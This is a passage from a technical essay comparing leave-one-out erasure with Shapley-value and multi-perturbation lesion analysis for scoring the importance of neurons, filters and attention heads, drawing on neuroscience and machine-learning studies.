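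Interactions or a small systematic error could account for the difference. An error of −0.00002 per neuron, well below the measurement floor, adds up to −0.002 over 100 neurons. Mishra's fast method for estimating single-neuron effects had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with true erasure. The results are a good reason to score neurons in groups, but they don't show how the neurons in a group interact.

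A score can also be wrong because the researcher erased the wrong thing. Huang found code that was supposed to zero one head in GPT-2 small but applied the zeroing after the model had mixed the outputs of all the heads in that layer. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

With the correct method, Huang used half of the copying examples to choose five heads and the other half to test them. Erasing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads lowered it as much.

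Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where an erasure might disrupt almost any task. Huang therefore subtracted the damage that the same erasures did to addition. The remaining difference was 0.139, and about 8% of random sets had a difference at least that large. In a rerun with more examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 and that share rose to 27%. The five heads matter for copying, but these results don't show that they matter more for copying than for other tasks.

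## Whole networks: estimating Shapley values for every unit

Neuroscientists have long known that erasing one unit at a time can mislead. They learn what parts of a brain do from lesions, or damage to particular places. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) questioned whether single lesions are adequate even for simple neuronal systems. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) then introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), which treats neurons or brain regions as players and estimates their Shapley values from the effects of many combined lesions.

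Biologists rarely have data on every combination. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, applied MSA to five yeast genes that help repair DNA. Deleting one gene often has little visible effect, because a duplicate gene or another pathway may do the same job. Experiments covered 21 of the 32 combinations of deletions, and a regression model predicted the other 11. For eight pairs of sensory neurons in a worm, the data covered only 31 of 256 combinations. In a simulated network, researchers can measure any combination they need.

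### A network that plays Space Invaders

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single lesions with MSA in a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm produced the network's wiring. Twelve input neurons, labelled with negative numbers, receive a compressed version of the screen, and six output neurons represent the possible actions. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player.

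They lesioned a connection by blocking its signal and a neuron by cutting all its connections. They tested each single lesion in 512 trials of 16 games. To estimate the Shapley values, they sampled 1,000 orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which produced about 70,000 combinations of lesions.

| Element | Effect of erasing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 0 | Almost none | Highest of all neurons |
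| Neurons −1 and −9 | Largest losses of any neurons | Below neuron 0 |
| Neurons 4 and −5 | Score improves | Not notably negative |
| Connection from neuron 0 to itself | Largest loss of any connection | Highest of all connections |
| Connection from −4 to 0 | Almost none | Strongly negative |

The single lesions already look contradictory. Cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, but removing the whole neuron, including that connection, did almost no damage.

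Neuron 0 stands for doing nothing. Input −4 excites it and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 overpowers the other actions and the player freezes. If the input is removed too, neuron 0 loses that excitation and the network plays normally again. Neuroscientists call such a recovery after a second lesion the Sprague effect, first observed in the vision of cats.

We can treat the loop and the input as players in a two-player game. The payoff is −1 if the network freezes, which happens only when the input is present without the loop, and 0 if it plays normally. The LOO scores are then 1 for the loop and 0 for the input, and the Shapley values are ½ and −½. The input's LOO score of zero hides a harm that the loop prevents, whereas in the earlier cases of redundancy a zero hid a contribution that a unit could make.

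This doesn't explain why neuron 0 ranks first among the neurons. Erasing the neuron always removes its loop and its input together, which is the harmless combination. Its LOO score is near zero, so its high Shapley value must come from sets in which other neurons are missing, but Fakhar and Hilgetag measured interactions only between connections.

They also recorded how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Lesions that changed these correlations more also tended to lower the score more, but the size of the change was unrelated to the Shapley values. Both measurements come from the same single lesions, so both miss any effect that appears only when two elements are gone. Their agreement therefore doesn't confirm the single-lesion ranking.

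### Tests with a known answer

Fakhar and Hilgetag call the single-lesion ranking biased, but nobody independently knows the correct ranking for their network. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) simulated patients' scores so that they would know which brain regions determined them. They took the real brain damage of 581 stroke patients, divided the brain into 41 regions and let one or two chosen regions determine each patient's score. They then tested whether each method could identify the chosen regions in 41 single-region models and 50 two-region models.

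Two of the four methods analysed each region separately, for example by comparing patients with and without damage there. They did badly because a stroke usually damages several neighbouring regions, so the effects of damage to one region can be attributed to another. These comparisons are not LOO scores, since the patients also differ in their other injuries.

Multi-area pattern prediction (MAPP) is the method most like LOO. It predicts the patients' scores from all 41 regions, then leaves out one region at a time and records how much the error rises. The table gives the percentage of regions each method classified correctly and the percentage of total credit it gave to the wrong regions.

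| Simulated function | Correct: comparing patients | Correct: MAPP | Correct: MSA | Misplaced credit: MAPP | Misplaced credit: MSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region, intact or not | 48 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| One region, graded | 46 | 96 | 95 | 2 | 7 |
| Two regions, both needed | 35 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Two regions, either enough | 47 | 98 | 93 | 1 | 12 |
| Two regions, product of their intactness | 33 | 53 | 59 | 8 | 18 |
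| Two regions, average of their intactness | 33 | 52 | 64 | 9 | 19 |
| Two regions, graded mutual inhibition | 45 | 79 | 94 | 17 | 21 |

MAPP did at least as well as MSA on the first four functions and misplaced less credit on all the graded ones, but MSA classified more regions correctly when two regions contributed in a graded way. The average is additive, although Zavaglia and colleagues call it a redundant function. For both methods, they tried several ways of preparing the training data and kept the most accurate one, which isn't possible with real patients because the correct answer is unknown.

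MAPP can find both regions of an OR by leaving out the data on one region at a time, because many patients have damage in the other region. In those patients the remaining region determines the score, so predictions get worse without data on it. A researcher who erases single units from an intact network never sees such cases. The study is therefore better evidence for measuring many combinations of damage than for averaging them as Shapley values do.

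### Sampling orders

To estimate Shapley values, one restores the units in randomly sampled orders and averages each unit's contributions over those orders instead of all $n!$ orders.

Suppose a payoff of 6 requires unit 3 and at least one of units 1 and 2. Four random orders might give these contributions:

| Order | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
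| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Exact Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The estimates add up to 6, as they do after any number of orders, but the estimate for unit 2 is zero even though it can replace unit 1. Unit 2 gets credit only in the order 3, 2, 1, and the chance of missing that order in four draws is $(5/6)^4$, or about 48%. A short run can therefore give a backup a score of zero, just as LOO does.

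The standard error of an estimate is $s/\sqrt m$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the unit's contributions and $m$ is the number of orders. For unit 2, $s$ is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, so the standard error is 1.12 after four orders and 0.1 after 500. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders.

Sampling is unnecessary with so few units. The four orders in the table already include all eight sets, which is enough to compute the exact values without another run. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) note in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* that sampling has little advantage when there are few units, and that each further order needs fewer new measurements because some of its sets have already been measured.

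In large networks, different orders rarely produce the same set of erased units, so few runs can be shared between them. Each order of BERT's 144 heads requires 143 runs, besides the two with all heads intact and all heads erased. A thousand orders therefore take about 143,000 runs per input, compared with 145 for all the LOO scores. But the same runs can be used to calculate Shapley values for many payoffs. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, use MSA to measure each unit's contribution to thousands of output pixels, tokens or logits, which gives a map of contributions instead of a single score.

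### Neuron Shapley

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) had earlier scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, using mean erasure with classification accuracy as the payoff. A filter responds to the same pattern anywhere in an image. Two shortcuts made the computation feasible.

The first was truncation. They erased filters from the intact network in a random order, and once accuracy fell below a threshold, they gave every remaining filter a contribution of zero for that order. Erasing a random tenth of the filters was enough to push accuracy below the threshold, so truncation avoided about 90% of the runs.

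The other shortcut was to stop sampling a filter early. They only wanted to identify the top 100 filters, so they kept a confidence interval for each filter's value and stopped once the interval lay clearly above or below the value of the 100th filter. Their intervals rest on a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

$$|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)\,s_i^2}{m}}+\frac{7L\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(m-1)}.$$

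Here $\hat\phi_i$ is the estimate, $s_i^2$ is the variance of the filter's sampled contributions and $L$ is the width of the range they can fall in, which Ghorbani and Zou set to 1. With $\alpha=0.05$, reducing the last term to their tolerance of 0.0001 takes about 86,000 samples, even for a filter whose contribution never varies. In a smaller network, stopping early reduced the average number of samples to 8.7% of what full sampling needed, and the two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.988. Ghorbani and Zou conclude that the bound is too pessimistic. Even with both shortcuts, estimating the values for Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

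Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

Ghorbani and Zou also compared their ranking with LOO on four kinds of image, including zebras and carousels. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class reduced accuracy on that class more than removing those with the highest LOO scores, but they show this only in a graph. For carousels, they give figures comparing Shapley values with neuron conductance, a method that uses gradients. Accuracy was 20% after removing the top ten filters by Shapley value and 64% after removing the top ten by conductance.

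Removing filters together favours a score that accounts for joint erasures. If only one filter were removed, the one ranked first by LOO would by definition be the most damaging. The comparison shows that Shapley values are more useful for choosing a group to remove, at least for these four classes.

Ghorbani and Zou also used negative values to improve a network that classified faces by gender. They erased the filters that most reduced accuracy on a test set balanced by gender and skin colour. Accuracy on the faces of Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9% without retraining.

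### Erasing most of the heads at once

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied which heads carry information from an image to the model's answer. They asked ten models to name the main object in an image. To erase a head, they replaced what it reads from the image with an average over 100 other images.

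In 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the logit when erased. Kim and colleagues suspected that other heads were compensating for the erased one, but scores can be small without compensation. If the model's 1,024 heads all contributed equally and independently, each would account for about 0.1%.

They then erased a random 75% of the heads, 10,000 times for each image, and fitted a linear regression that predicts the logit from which heads are intact, using each head's coefficient as its score. The scores measure roughly what a head adds when about a quarter of the heads are intact, so they are not Shapley values, which give every set size the same weight. In every model, the regression explained more than 77% of the variance on average.

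Kim and colleagues tested the ranking in two ways. Starting with every head erased, they counted how many of the top heads they had to restore to recover 80% of the logit. Starting from the intact model, they counted how many they had to erase to bring it below 20%. The regression ranking needed fewer heads than the single-erasure ranking in both tests.

The second count was much larger than the first, and the gap widened in larger models. This is better evidence of redundancy than the small single-head scores. If the payoff were additive, heads that restore 80% of the logit on their own would also remove 80% when erased, so the two counts would be almost equal.

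The method also takes a lot of compute, about 0.81 GPU hours per image for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some recent work avoids this by computing a different quantity under the same name. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks heads by Shapley-based scores from a separate classifier, which uses attention patterns to predict whether the language model's output is correct. Those scores measure how much the classifier relies on each head's pattern, and a pattern can be a symptom of an error without causing it.

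*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a payoff based on how varied the heads' attention is, which requires no erasure. It also keeps only the dividends of single heads and pairs:

$$\phi_i\approx\Delta(\{i\})+\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}\Delta(\{i,j\}),$$

where $\Delta$ is the dividend. This shortcut can fail badly when units are redundant. If any one of three units can supply a payoff of 1, each single dividend is 1 and each pair's dividend is −1, so the formula gives each unit $1-½-½=0$ instead of ⅓. With four such units, it gives each −½. The method prunes the heads with the lowest scores, so on such a payoff it could remove every copy.

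### Badly damaged networks

The main objection to Shapley values for a whole network is that most of the sets they average over leave the network badly damaged. In Inception-v3, about 90% of the set sizes are too small for the network to work. A filter's effect in such a damaged network may be a poor guide to its effect in the intact one. A LOO test removes only one filter, so it changes the intact network as little as possible.

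How much this matters depends on the payoff. Accuracy stays near its floor once the network has failed, so most later contributions are close to zero. A logit difference has no floor, so it can keep changing after the network can no longer do the task, and those changes count as much in the average as any others.

Even contributions of zero affect the ranking. Suppose a network with many units works normally until a random tenth of them are erased, then fails completely. One unit adds 1 point to the payoff as long as the network works. Two others are perfect substitutes and jointly add 1 point. Leaving aside credit for the collapse itself, the first unit earns its point only if it is among the first tenth erased, so its Shapley value is 0.1. A substitute earns the point only if both substitutes are in the first tenth and it is erased second, so its value is $½\times0.01=0.005$. In a network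 that never failed, the values would be 1 and ½, so the collapse raises the ratio between them from 2 to 20. Even exact Shapley values can therefore give backups very little credit.

One reply is to erase units more gently. Li and Janson replaced components with optimized constants, although they tested this mainly on single components. Kim and colleagues blocked only what a head reads from the image and left its processing of the text alone. They also varied the share of heads they erased from 12.5% to 87.5%, and the rankings were better when they erased more than half, even on the test that starts from the intact model. So on this task, heavily damaged models gave useful information about the intact one.

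Another reply is to treat only the heads of one circuit as players and keep everything else intact. In the two-player game between the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small, at most 11 of the model's 144 heads are missing at once. But someone has to choose the players first, and a backup that isn't chosen stays intact in every set and can hide the players' contributions.

One can also give larger sets more weight, as other semivalues do. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates Shapley values for layers by removing at most four at a time, because performance falls to random guessing when many are missing. With this limit, if any one of five layers can do a job, at least one is always left to do it, so none of the five gets credit for it.

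Researchers who sample orders can group each unit's contributions by how many other units were missing at the time, so they don't have to choose one set of weights in advance. With 1,000 orders of 144 heads, each head comes up only about seven times in each position, so researchers would have to pool neighbouring positions. Suppose a head has two perfect backups and any one of the three is enough for a payoff of 1. The head's average contribution is then 0 when no other head is missing, about 0.01 when a random tenth are missing and about 0.25 when half are. Random erasures therefore reveal this redundancy clearly only when many heads are missing. A researcher who already suspects which heads are the backups can erase just those two, which raises the head's contribution to 1 and leaves the other 141 heads intact.
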